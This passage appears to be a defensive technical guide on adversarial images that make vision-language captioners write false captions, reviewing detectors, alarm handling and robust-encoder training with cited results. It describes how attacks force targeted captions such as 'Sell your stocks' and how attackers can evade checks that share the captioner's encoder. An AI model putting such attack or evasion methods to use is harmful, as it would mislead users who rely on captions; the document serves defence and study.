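Averaging over tokens keeps long captions from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. A decoder producing garbled text may be uncertain at many steps, which lowers the score. But an attacker who wants a particular caption can maximise its log probability, as Chen and colleagues did in one version of their attack. This raises the score, so a false caption can score higher than a true one.

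*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested a similar check on image classification. It flags a picture when CLIP has low confidence in its most likely label. The AUC is the chance that a random attacked picture looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Against one attack, the AUC was 58% to 74% on one collection of pictures and about 99% to 100% on another. Confidence in captions may vary less, but a threshold set on one collection may not work on another.

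Grammar and repetition checks catch captions that break off or loop. For grammar, comparing a caption's structure with that of the captioner's output on clean pictures works better than a strict grammar checker, because many good captions are not complete sentences. For example, "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" has no main verb. For loops, the operator can measure the share of repeated four-word runs and flag captions that reach the length limit. The repetition threshold depends on the model, because some models repeat themselves much more than others even on clean pictures.

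The teddy bear caption that Chen and colleagues forced a model to produce for a picture of a stop sign would probably pass all these checks. It uses only ordinary letters, has a normal structure, repeats no run of four words and ends where it should. The same caption would be correct for a picture of a teddy bear on a bed, so checking the text alone cannot reliably show that it is false.

### Comparing the caption with the picture

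The operator can compute the CLIP score for every upload and flag captions that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator scores a large set of clean captions from the service and chooses how many false alarms to accept. If flagging 1% of clean captions is acceptable, for example, the threshold is the score that 1% of them fall below. Scoring captions paired with the wrong pictures then shows how many unrelated captions the threshold would catch.

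Checking a caption against its picture with CLIP takes little compute, because CLIP processes each only once. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's confidence check also runs the picture through CLIP once, and it took about 6 milliseconds per picture on a fast graphics card.

The check misses wrong details. A more serious weakness in use is that the operator can score the caption only against the altered picture, and the perturbation may mislead CLIP too.

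Checking a caption with the same image encoder as the captioner can miss an attack. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign so that its features in a CLIP encoder are close to those of a teddy bear photograph. A captioner with that encoder describes a teddy bear, and if the operator checks the caption with the same encoder, the false caption gets a high score. This can easily happen in practice, since LLaVA and other captioners use publicly available CLIP encoders.

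*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with others, including a CLIP similarity check. Across twelve combinations of model and attack, the CLIP check classified 51% to 62% of pictures correctly. Half the pictures were clean, so guessing would have given 50%.

Their own method shows the effect of sharing an encoder more directly. It generates a new picture from the caption and measures how similar that picture is to the uploaded one. The table gives results for the same attack on one captioner, UniDiffuser, measured with two CLIP encoders.

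| Encoder used for the check | Average similarity, clean | Average similarity, attacked | Pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.720 | 0.414 | 91.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.750 | 0.807 | 36.6% |

With ViT-B/32, the attacked pictures looked more consistent with their captions than the clean ones did, and the check caught only about 37% of the attacked pictures. Fares and colleagues warn that an encoder is unreliable for this check if the attacker used it to make the attack, which probably explains this result. ViT-B/32 did not produce this reversal for the other three captioners in the comparison.

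The operator should check captions with an encoder different from the captioner's, and preferably with several. This check helps less against attacks such as M-Attack, which target several CLIP encoders at once.

### Checking features, attention and hidden states

Some detectors ignore the caption and examine how a model processes the picture. They add little time, but most need access to the captioner's internal values. An operator who rents a commercial model does not have that access.

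The main method from Vashagh and Razavi-Far avoids this requirement by using a separate copy of CLIP. It compares the picture with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It also compares three slightly shifted, blurred or otherwise altered versions of the picture with the same prompts. From the similarities it computes 43 numbers, including:

- how the similarity is spread over the seven categories;
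- whether prompts with related meanings get similar values;
- how far the values are from those of clean pictures;
- how much they change between the picture and its altered versions.

A small neural network then classifies the picture as clean or attacked.

When the researchers trained this network on one attack and tested it on four others, its AUC was between 90% and almost 100%. On the attack it was trained on, it caught 93% of attacked pictures and flagged 5% of clean ones. It caught 74% using only the category values, and 88% using the changes between versions as well. The full check takes about 30 milliseconds per picture.

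Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested the detector against attackers who knew about it. It performed clearly worse, but still better than four older detectors that measure distances between features. The tests used image classification, and the attacks targeted the same CLIP model that the detector used. An operator would need to test the detector on captions and on attacks made with the captioner's own encoder.

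*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) detects attacked pictures from the vision-language model's own attention patterns. It prompts the model with an irrelevant yes-or-no question about the picture, such as "Is there a clock?", and discards the answer. It records how much weight the first generated token gives to each of 32 picture tokens in each of the model's 32 layers. A simple linear classifier, trained on 5,000 clean pictures and attacked copies of them, then uses these 1,024 numbers to classify the picture as clean or attacked. Checking a picture takes one extra run of the model, with a very short output.

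The table gives the results for COCO pictures and the model InstructBLIP. The classifier's training pictures came from an attack on the model's output.

| Attack in the test | Clean pictures per attacked picture | Attacked pictures caught | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the model's output | 1 | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| On the model's output | 10 | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| On the encoder | 1 | 100% | 90.9% |
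| On the encoder | 10 | 100% | 50.0% |

The classifier caught the encoder attack without having been trained on it. But these figures imply false alarms on 10% of clean pictures in the encoder tests and 1% in the others. Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch between the training and test attacks. That can't be the whole reason, because a fixed classifier's false-alarm rate depends only on the clean pictures. Either the clean pictures or the classifier must have differed between the tests, so an operator can't tell which rate to expect.

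The attacks in these results were not designed to evade the detector, so the results don't show how well it would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

Other detectors look for a direction in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (2024) describes NEARSIDE, a method that uses matched pairs of clean and attacked inputs to compute an "attacking direction", the typical change in hidden state that the attack causes. It then flags new inputs whose hidden states are very similar to this direction. This takes little compute because the model produces the hidden states anyway.

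The attacks in NEARSIDE make a model give harmful replies, so its direction represents a change from harmless to harmful behaviour. A false caption about a teddy bear is harmless in this sense, so it may not move the hidden state in that direction. Different false captions may also move the hidden state in different directions, and a single direction would then not detect them all.

Another difficulty is that harmless pictures and pictures designed to elicit harmful replies can shift the hidden state in almost the same direction. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.949 out of 1 between the two directions in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and of at least 0.75 in all 15 cases in the audit. The shifts differed in size. A detector that uses the cosine would ignore this difference, but one that measures how far the hidden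 state moves along the direction could use it.

An attacker who has the model can also compute such a direction. Until someone tests this on false captions, an operator should assume that a well-informed attacker could avoid the detector.

### Captioning altered copies

An attack depends on a precise pattern of pixel values. A little blur or compression can disturb this pattern and change the caption, while the caption of a clean picture normally keeps the same subject. The operator can therefore caption several altered copies and measure how well the captions agree. Doing this for every picture is expensive, so Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, designed a system that first clears most clean pictures without any extra captions. It has four stages:

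1. Early detection. The software makes ten copies of the picture using large crops, hidden pixels, blur and JPEG compression. It runs them through the captioner's image encoder and averages the similarity between their features and those of the original. If the average is high enough, the service returns the normal caption and stops. The threshold lets about 95% of clean pictures through.
2. Repeated captions. For the remaining pictures, the captioner describes the original and all ten copies.
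3. Late detection. The software measures how much the eleven captions differ in meaning. If they agree closely, the service returns the original caption.
4. Consolidation. The language model Gemma-3-27B receives the captions, but not the picture, and combines the details that most of them share into a new caption.

The late stage uses a method from JailGuard, an earlier detector. It converts each caption to an embedding, computes the similarity Sᵢₖ between every pair of captions, and divides each caption's similarities by their sum. This gives a distribution Qᵢ for each caption i. The software then compares these distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

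Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) × log(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two captions describe a stop sign and have a similarity of 0.9, while a third describes a teddy bear and has a similarity of 0.1 with each of them. Every caption has a similarity of 1 with itself. The distributions are (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) and (0.08, 0.08, 0.83). The divergence is about 0.005 between the two stop sign captions, but about 1.5 from the first caption to the third. The software flags the picture if any pair exceeds the threshold, so one unusual caption is enough to cause an alarm.

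Kadvil and colleagues tested three captioners on 1,000 COCO pictures. The MF-ii and MixAttack attacks used the captioner's encoder, while M-Attack relied on transfer from other models. The table shows the share of clean pictures that the system judged clean and the share of attacked pictures that it detected.

| Captioner | Clean pictures cleared | MF-ii caught | MixAttack caught | M-Attack caught |
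|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.0% | 98.7% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The attacks the system missed were probably weak. It missed 8.8% of the pictures attacked with MixAttack on Qwen3-VL, but the final captions scored almost the same for similarity to human captions as when the researchers ran all four stages on every picture (0.704 versus 0.705). If the missed attacks had been typical, with an average score of 0.565, the gap would have been about 0.012 instead of 0.001.

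The examples include fluent but false captions, which text checks miss. LLaVA described an attacked picture of a dog with a frisbee as a red fire hydrant, and the system recovered a correct description. In another case, the original caption described a coconut beauty product, while captions of the altered copies agreed on a snowy park with a bench. A bird and a green object appeared in only a few captions, so Gemma left them out.

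On one graphics card, LLaVA took 1.8 seconds to write a normal caption, and the early stage raised this to 1.9 seconds. A picture that went through all four stages took 22.9 seconds, including 18 seconds for the repeated captions. When 95% of the pictures were clean, the average time per picture was 3.8 seconds. If attacks were very rare, it would be about 2.9 seconds, because roughly 5% of clean pictures would still need the repeated captions. SmoothVLM, an older method that also captions altered copies, took 52.7 seconds for every picture.

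The system's threshold depends on the type of picture. When Kadvil and colleagues used the COCO threshold on another collection, Flickr8k, the system raised more false alarms on clean pictures. These false alarms mainly waste time, because the consolidated caption is usually still correct.

Captions can also agree with each other and still be wrong. For one picture of two motorcycles, most of the altered copies produced captions with three, so the final caption had three too. An attack that survives the alterations can cause the same problem. M-Attack uses cropping when it creates a perturbation. With cropped copies alone, the final captions scored 0.359, almost the same as with no defence (0.360). The mixture of crops, masking, blur and compression raised the score to 0.673.

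M-Attack is the closest Kadvil and colleagues come to testing an attacker who knows about VALD. It accounts for one type of alteration but was not designed to evade VALD, so the high detection rates apply to attackers who do not take the detector into account.

### Redrawing the picture from the caption

MirrorCheck uses an image generator to turn the caption back into a picture. If the captioner describes a stop sign as a teddy bear, the generator draws a teddy bear, and the software compares that drawing with the uploaded picture. It converts both to embeddings and raises an alarm if

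cos(z_upload, z_redrawn) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets using clean and attacked pictures. The method works with any captioner, since it needs only the picture and the caption.

A picture redrawn from its caption never matches the original exactly, even when the caption is correct. The caption "a man riding a wave", for example, does not specify the colour of the surfboard or the direction of the wave. For the captioner BLIP, the average similarity between original and redrawn pictures, measured with ResNet-50, was 0.699 for clean pictures and 0.395 for pictures altered by one attack. But some clean pictures scored as low as 0.162 and some attacked ones as high as 0.823, so no threshold can separate the two groups completely.

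Fares and colleagues also built a randomised version. For each picture, it randomly selects an image generator and several encoders from a larger set and adds slight noise to the encoders' parameters, so an attacker cannot know exactly which models will check the picture.

The researchers compared both versions with other detectors, using equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. The table shows the range of accuracy across the models and attacks in each group.

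| Method | What it compares | Describing pictures | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | The picture and the model's reply | 55–62% | 51–56% |
| Five-model vote | Replies from five different models | 64–70% | 57–62% |
| JailGuard | Replies for filtered copies | 79–89% | 81–87% |
| SmoothVLM | Replies for copies with altered patches | 77–87% | 74–85% |
| DPS | Replies for cropped copies | 81–95% | 82–86% |
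| MirrorCheck | The picture and a redrawing | 89–98% | 66–85% |
| MirrorCheck, randomised | The picture and a redrawing | 93–99% | 67–92% |

Redrawing worked best for captions but not for some question-answering tasks, possibly because an answer such as "yes" or "two" gives an image generator very little to draw. Fares and colleagues had to adapt JailGuard, SmoothVLM and DPS, which were designed to defend against harmful replies, so better settings might narrow redrawing's lead on captions.

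The accuracy figures also don't show the many false alarms. When the basic version averaged the results of five encoders, it flagged about 9% to 22% of clean pictures, depending on the captioner and attack. An operator could adjust the threshold to lower this rate, but would then miss more attacks.

The full check takes about 15 seconds per picture, with 0.2 seconds for the caption, 5 for the drawing and 10 for the comparison. Fares and colleagues say that using 10 drawing steps instead of 50 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds. This seems to leave out the comparison, because the caption and the faster drawing, at 0.2 seconds and 1 second, already add up to 1.2. An operator should measure the complete check before relying on the lower figure.

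Fares and colleagues tested attackers who knew of the detector. The randomised version remained very accurate in their main test, but that test used only ten combinations of picture and target. In another test, accuracy was close to chance when the check used a single encoder that the attacker knew, and better when it used more encoders. Randomisation and several encoders therefore seem worthwhile, but the evidence is too limited to show that the method can withstand a determined attacker.

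### What an alarm is worth

The following table summarises the checks from cheap to costly.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost per picture | Attacker who knows of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and bytes | � and unexpected characters | Fluent false captions | Almost none | Avoids it with a fluent caption |
| Probability, grammar, repetition | Many garbled or looping captions | Fluent false captions | Almost none | Avoids it with a fluent caption |
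| CLIP score | Captions on another subject | Wrong details, attacks on the same encoder | A few milliseconds | Can include the encoder in the attack |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Unusual responses to general prompts | Wrong captions of clean pictures | 13 to 30 milliseconds | Tested: weaker but still useful |
| Zhang, Xie and colleagues | Unusual attention patterns | Wrong captions of clean pictures | One short extra run | Not part of the results above |
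| Kadvil and colleagues | Unstable features and captions | Errors that most copies share | 0.1 to 21 extra seconds | Not tested directly |
| Fares and colleagues | Captions that lead to a different picture | Small errors | About 15 seconds | Tested: mixed results |

A detector with a high accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare among ordinary uploads. Suppose a service receives a million pictures, of which 100 are attacked. Its detector catches 95% of the attacked pictures and flags 1% of the clean ones. The alarms consist of:

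- 100 × 0.95 = 95 attacked pictures;
- 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 clean pictures.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. At ten seconds per flagged picture, a person would need 28 hours to find those 95. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

VALD's results show the same effect in a less extreme case. Kadvil and colleagues tested it on a mixture in which 95% of the pictures were clean. VALD caught every picture attacked with MF-ii and classified 96.2% of all pictures correctly, but it also flagged 4% of the clean pictures, so only 56.8% of its alarms were real. If 100 pictures in a million were attacked and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about 0.25% of its alarms would be real.

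A second detector can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it also catches 95% of attacked pictures and flags 1% of clean ones, and that the two detectors' errors are independent. If only pictures flagged by both detectors count, about 90 real and 100 false alarms would remain of the original 10,094, so nearly half would be real. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because the same clean pictures, such as collages or very dark photographs, may trigger false alarms in both detectors. Combining different kinds of checks makes shared errors less likely.

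Running the fastest checks first also saves a lot of computing time. At 15 seconds per picture, a single graphics card would take about 174 days to redraw all one million pictures, but only about 42 hours to redraw the 10,094 flagged ones.

Some alarms on clean pictures are still useful, because a CLIP check or a redrawing may also detect the captioner's ordinary mistakes. For a blind user who relies on the caption, it makes little difference whether an attacker or the captioner caused the error. The operator should therefore count wrong captions and confirmed attacks separately.

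### What to do after an alarm

The operator should begin with the steps that preserve evidence and protect the user, then rule out simple faults before spending time on a possible attack:

1. Withhold the caption and tell the user that no reliable description is available. Save the uploaded file without resizing or compressing it, since either could destroy the perturbation. Save the token numbers, the raw bytes and the software version as well.
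2. If the caption contains �, check the bytes for a harmless cause, such as a streaming fault or a length limit.
3. Run a fixed set of clean pictures through the same server. If their captions also contain errors, suspect a serving fault, compare the results with those from another server, and consider reversing the latest change.
4. If the clean pictures are fine, caption the flagged picture again with the same settings, then caption several altered copies. An attack becomes more likely if mild blur or compression changes the subject of the caption completely.
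5. Check the original caption with an encoder from a different model family, and redraw the picture if the result is still unclear.
6. Ask a person to compare the caption with the picture. If the caption is correct, release it and record a false alarm.
7. If the caption is wrong, look for evidence of an attack. The best evidence is an unaltered copy of the picture that gets a correct caption and differs from the upload only by a faint pattern. Several similar alarms from one account also make an attack more likely. Without such evidence, record an ordinary captioning error.

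## Making the captioner harder to mislead

Detectors leave the captioner itself as vulnerable as before. A repair has to stop a faint change in the pixels from causing a large change in the caption. The operator can train the captioner on attacked pictures, replace its encoder with one whose features change less, or clean each picture before captioning it. (Forbidding invalid bytes removes the � but leaves the false description.)

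### Adding attacked pictures to the training data

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, attacks the model while training it. For a captioner with parameters θ, the objective is

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of −log P_θ(correct caption | I + δ)]

where the perturbation δ must stay within the budget. The inner step finds the perturbation that makes the correct caption least likely, and the outer step adjusts θ to make that caption likely anyway. Every adjustment changes which perturbations work, so the trainer must compute a new attack at each step. With ten attack steps per picture, this takes roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training.

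A method that takes less computation is to make a batch of attack pictures once and mix them into the training data. Li and colleagues did this with Show, Attend and Tell, using their own attack, AICAttack. They retrained only the decoder, then ran new attacks on each retrained model. The table gives their BLEU-1 results on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column adds the reported change to the clean score.

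| Training data | Clean score | Reported change under attack | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of COCO | 71.824 | −59.124 | 12.7 |
| All, plus 1,000 attacked pictures | 71.811 | −58.273 | 13.5 |
| All, plus 2,000 | 71.821 | −58.031 | 13.8 |
| All, plus 3,000 | 71.851 | −57.336 | 14.5 |
| All, plus 5,000 | 71.887 | −56.731 | 15.2 |
| 5% of COCO | 56.333 | −21.592 | 34.7 |
| 5%, plus 100 attacked pictures | 59.584 | −4.261 | 55.3 |

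If the results are taken at face value, training on 1,000 attacked pictures lowered the clean score by 0.013 and barely reduced the damage. Such a small effect would not be surprising, since COCO has more than 80,000 training pictures and the encoder stayed the same. A large gain appeared only when training data were scarce.

But the figures can't all be right. Unrelated captions usually get a BLEU-1 of about 35 on this scale, so the score of 12.7 left in the first row is implausibly low. It also exactly matches the drop in the paper's main results, where the same attack on the same type of captioner lowers BLEU-1 by only 0.127 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 12.7 points. BLEU-2 has the same match, with 18.8 points left in the first row and a drop of 0.188 in the main results.

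Li and colleagues may therefore have mistaken the drop for the score after the attack. In that case, the real drop grew from 12.7 to 15.2 points as they added attacked pictures, and retraining made the captioner slightly more vulnerable. But the same correction doesn't work for the small training set, because it would leave the retrained model with a BLEU-1 of about 4. Oddly, the model trained on 5% of the data also has a higher clean BLEU-2 than the one trained on all of it (51.4 against 50.4). Without the raw scores, the experiment is not good evidence for retraining, even when data are scarce.

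### Training the encoder to keep its features stable

Many captioners use a public CLIP encoder, so a more robust version of that encoder could protect all of them. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method called FARE, which fine-tunes a copy of the encoder with the objective

min over φ of the average of [max over δ of ‖φ(I + δ) − φ₀(I)‖²]

φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the copy. Training requires pictures but no captions or labels. It pulls the copy's features for each attacked picture back to those the original encoder gives the clean picture. Because this also keeps the features of clean pictures nearly unchanged, the operator can put the trained copy into an existing captioner without retraining the rest.

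Schlarmann and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the fine-tuning can change CLIP's similarity scores. If a picture's new embedding lies within a distance d of the old one, its cosine similarity to any sentence changes by at most 2d divided by the length of the embedding. For example, with a length of 10 and a distance of 0.5, the change is at most 0.1.

An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked pictures with text naming the right class, such as "A photo of a dog". This ties the encoder to the chosen classes and can distort the features of other things. TeCoA also compares features by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, so training can change the length without penalty. A captioner that uses the raw features would then receive quite different numbers.

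Both methods made two passes through ImageNet with ten attack steps per picture, which took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called CARE, which trains one copy of the encoder with each loss. An extra term keeps the two copies' outputs for clean pictures similar, and the final encoder is a running average of their parameters.

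The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO for LLaVA-1.5-7B with each encoder. The attack was white-box and used the gradients of the defended model.

| Encoder | Budget in training | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
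| CARE | 4/255 | 103.6 | 59.2 | 40.5 |

Training FARE with the larger budget lowers its score on clean pictures by 7.5 points and raises its score against the stronger attack by about 10. CARE is hardly better than FARE on this task. Nguyen and colleagues probably copied their scores for the older encoders from Schlarmann and colleagues, since the two sets match to the decimal. If the two teams sampled different pictures for the attack, that alone could explain a gap of two points.

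FARE does much better against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make the model output six sentences, such as "Sell your stocks", on 25 pictures each. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, they succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with FARE or TeCoA trained against changes of that size. The caption can still be wrong when the target sentence is blocked, as when LLaVA with TeCoA described an attacked picture of a yellow train as a yellow bus at a gas station. Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks on FARE largely succeeded when the limit was raised to 8/255.

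CIDEr understates what users lose on clean pictures. In a test that asks whether particular objects are present, LLaVA scored an F1 of 84.5 with the original encoder, 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. F1 penalizes both missed and invented objects. Reporting an object that isn't there is a serious error for a blind user, even without an attacker.

### Robust training on a much larger scale

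FARE has to stay close to the original CLIP features, and Malik and colleagues argue that this limits its robustness. They instead used encoders from the AdvXL family, which had already been adversarially trained on web-scale collections of pictures and captions. These encoders produce different features from CLIP's, so the researchers trained LLaVA to use them.

Such training takes a lot of computation, so Malik and colleagues first ran a less demanding test to choose the encoders. They fitted a single linear layer to convert each encoder's features into CLIP's, then checked how well the converted features classified attacked pictures. The large AdvXL encoders did well, while encoders with adversarial training on ImageNet alone did poorly. The captioning results followed the same pattern.

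The next table compares the encoders on COCO, again with CIDEr. Both attacks use APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. The single attack runs for 100 steps and tries to make one correct caption unlikely. The ensemble uses several correct captions, then attacks the pictures that withstood the first attempts again with more precise arithmetic. Both are white-box attacks on the defended model, and each attacked score comes from 500 pictures.

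| Encoder | Clean | Single, 4/255 | Single, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| FARE | 108.69 | 67.22 | 48.55 | 17.91 |
| Sim-CLIP, similar to FARE | 106.80 | 60.68 | 38.06 | 14.96 |
| ViT-B/16, robust training on ImageNet only | 77.31 | 53.46 | 29.34 | 11.34 |
| AdvXL-G, web pictures then ImageNet | 108.42 | 95.52 | 72.16 | 45.30 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, web pictures only | 120.31 | 102.26 | 80.96 | 53.14 |
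| AdvXLCLIP-H, larger version | 122.66 | 109.73 | 87.79 | 57.23 |

AdvXLCLIP-L loses only one point on clean pictures and keeps 44% of its clean score under the strongest attack, while FARE keeps 16%. It is the same size as the original CLIP encoder, so a larger network doesn't explain the difference. But part of the difference may come from LLaVA's training. Malik and colleagues describe FARE and Sim-CLIP as encoders to plug into a finished model, but also write that the comparison uses standard LLaVA training, so it is unclear whether the language model could adapt equally well to every encoder.

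Attack strength matters as much as the choice of encoder. FARE scores 48.55 against the single attack and 17.91 against the ensemble with the same budget. At 4/255, it scores 67.22 here but 40.9 in the results from Schlarmann and colleagues, who also used several correct captions. The picture resolution also differed, so the attack may not account for the whole gap.

These captioning tests stop at 8/255, half the budget that VLAttack used on OFA. OFA has its own encoder instead of CLIP's, so its operator could not just install one of these encoders. The FARE objective should work for other encoders, but someone would have to train them and test the result. None of the three papers reports counts of replacement characters. If unusual features cause these characters, more stable features would plausibly reduce them.

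### Training the rest of the captioner

Once the encoder is robust, the operator can also apply adversarial training to the whole system. Malik and colleagues used the objective given above during LLaVA's instruction tuning, when the model learns to follow requests. They computed each attack through the full model, with three steps and a budget of 4/255, but updated only the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder.

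The outcome depended on the encoder. The table gives average CIDEr scores for COCO and Flickr30k.

| Encoder and training | Clean | Single, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXLCLIP-L, standard | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 |
| Original CLIP, standard | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Original CLIP, adversarial | 54.8 | no figure | 0 |

Adversarial training raised caption scores by about two points under the ensemble attack but lowered them by four on clean pictures. With 500 pictures per collection, a two-point gain could be partly due to chance. The gain may not justify the loss for captions alone, although question answering improved more, from 25.9% to 30.2%.

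With the original CLIP encoder, the same training nearly halved the clean score and gave no protection. A plausible reason is that the attacked features no longer contained the information needed for the correct caption, so the language model could lower its loss only by relying more on its language prior and less on the picture. That would harm clean captions too. Updating the encoder during this stage didn't help either, and lowered AdvXLCLIP-L's score under the ensemble attack from 43.5 to 35.1. The encoder should therefore become robust first and then stay fixed.

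### Cleaning the picture before captioning

An operator who cannot retrain the captioner can alter each picture before it reaches the encoder. Blur, compression and random noise can disturb a perturbation, but they may also remove detail that the caption needs.

Malik and colleagues added random noise to pictures before giving them to LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. Captions of attacked pictures improved from almost worthless to about the level of the robust models, and captions of clean pictures changed little. The noise helped because it brought the features of attacked pictures closer to those of the clean versions, raising the average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. With their adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, which left much less room for improvement.

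The defence still worked against an attacker who expected noise and averaged the loss over many noisy copies. But Malik and colleagues found that it fails against an attacker who fully knows the defended system. They present it as a practical measure for when the attacker doesn't know how the operator processes pictures. Changing the prompt instead, for example by warning the model that someone may have altered the picture, helped only marginally against the ensemble attack.

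A single cleaned copy may still give a wrong caption. VALD, the system by Kadvil and colleagues, therefore combines captions from ten altered copies and the original. Its prompt tells a language model to do the following:

1. List the main objects in each caption.
2. Find the objects, attributes and relationships that recur.
3. Discard details that appear only in the caption of the unaltered upload and have no support elsewhere.
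4. Settle conflicts in favour of details that several captions share.
5. Write one description from what remains.

In one example, several captions mention a red and white stop sign, but only one includes "Give me a chance to see you", so the method removes that phrase. The method may work less well against an attacker who knows about it.

### Retesting after a repair

Attack pictures made for the original captioner are a poor test of a repaired one. Schlarmann and colleagues made attack pictures for LLaVA with its original encoder, then gave them to LLaVA with the FARE encoder. The table compares the results with those of a new attack made against LLaVA with FARE at the same budget of 4/255.

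| Encoder | CIDEr, old attack pictures | CIDEr, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 115.5 | 31.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

Testing with the old pictures makes both encoders look almost immune to attack and ranks their robustness in the wrong order. It is still worth doing as a separate test, because such pictures may already be in circulation, but it reveals little about how well the encoders would resist an attacker who adapts.

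The score of 115.5 is also higher than the same encoder's clean score of 109.9. The clean score covers all the pictures and the attacked score only 500, which probably explains this. A tester should avoid the problem by using the same pictures throughout:

1. Caption the same clean pictures before and after the repair, and count any new errors.
2. Attack the complete repaired system, including any cleaning step. If the cleaning is random, average the loss over many random versions.
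3. Give the attack enough steps and several correct captions to work against. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 steps for their targeted attacks because 500 were much less successful.
4. Recompute the chance level with captions from the repaired model. A vaguer captioner may write "a group of people" for many pictures, which fits more of them by luck.
5. Count unrelated captions and captions with � separately, before and after.

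Comparing captions for the same pictures before and after the repair also shows whether the repair causes new failures. Suppose 400 of 1,000 attacked captions were unrelated to their pictures before the repair and 150 are afterwards. The repair may have fixed 250 and broken none, or fixed 300 and broken 50. In the second case, the 50 newly broken captions would be worth examining.

Broken characters may be too rare for a small test to show whether a repair worked. If two captions in 1,000 contained � before the repair and none do afterwards, the repair may still have had no effect, because about one test in seven of that size would find no cases even if the true rate were still 0.2%.
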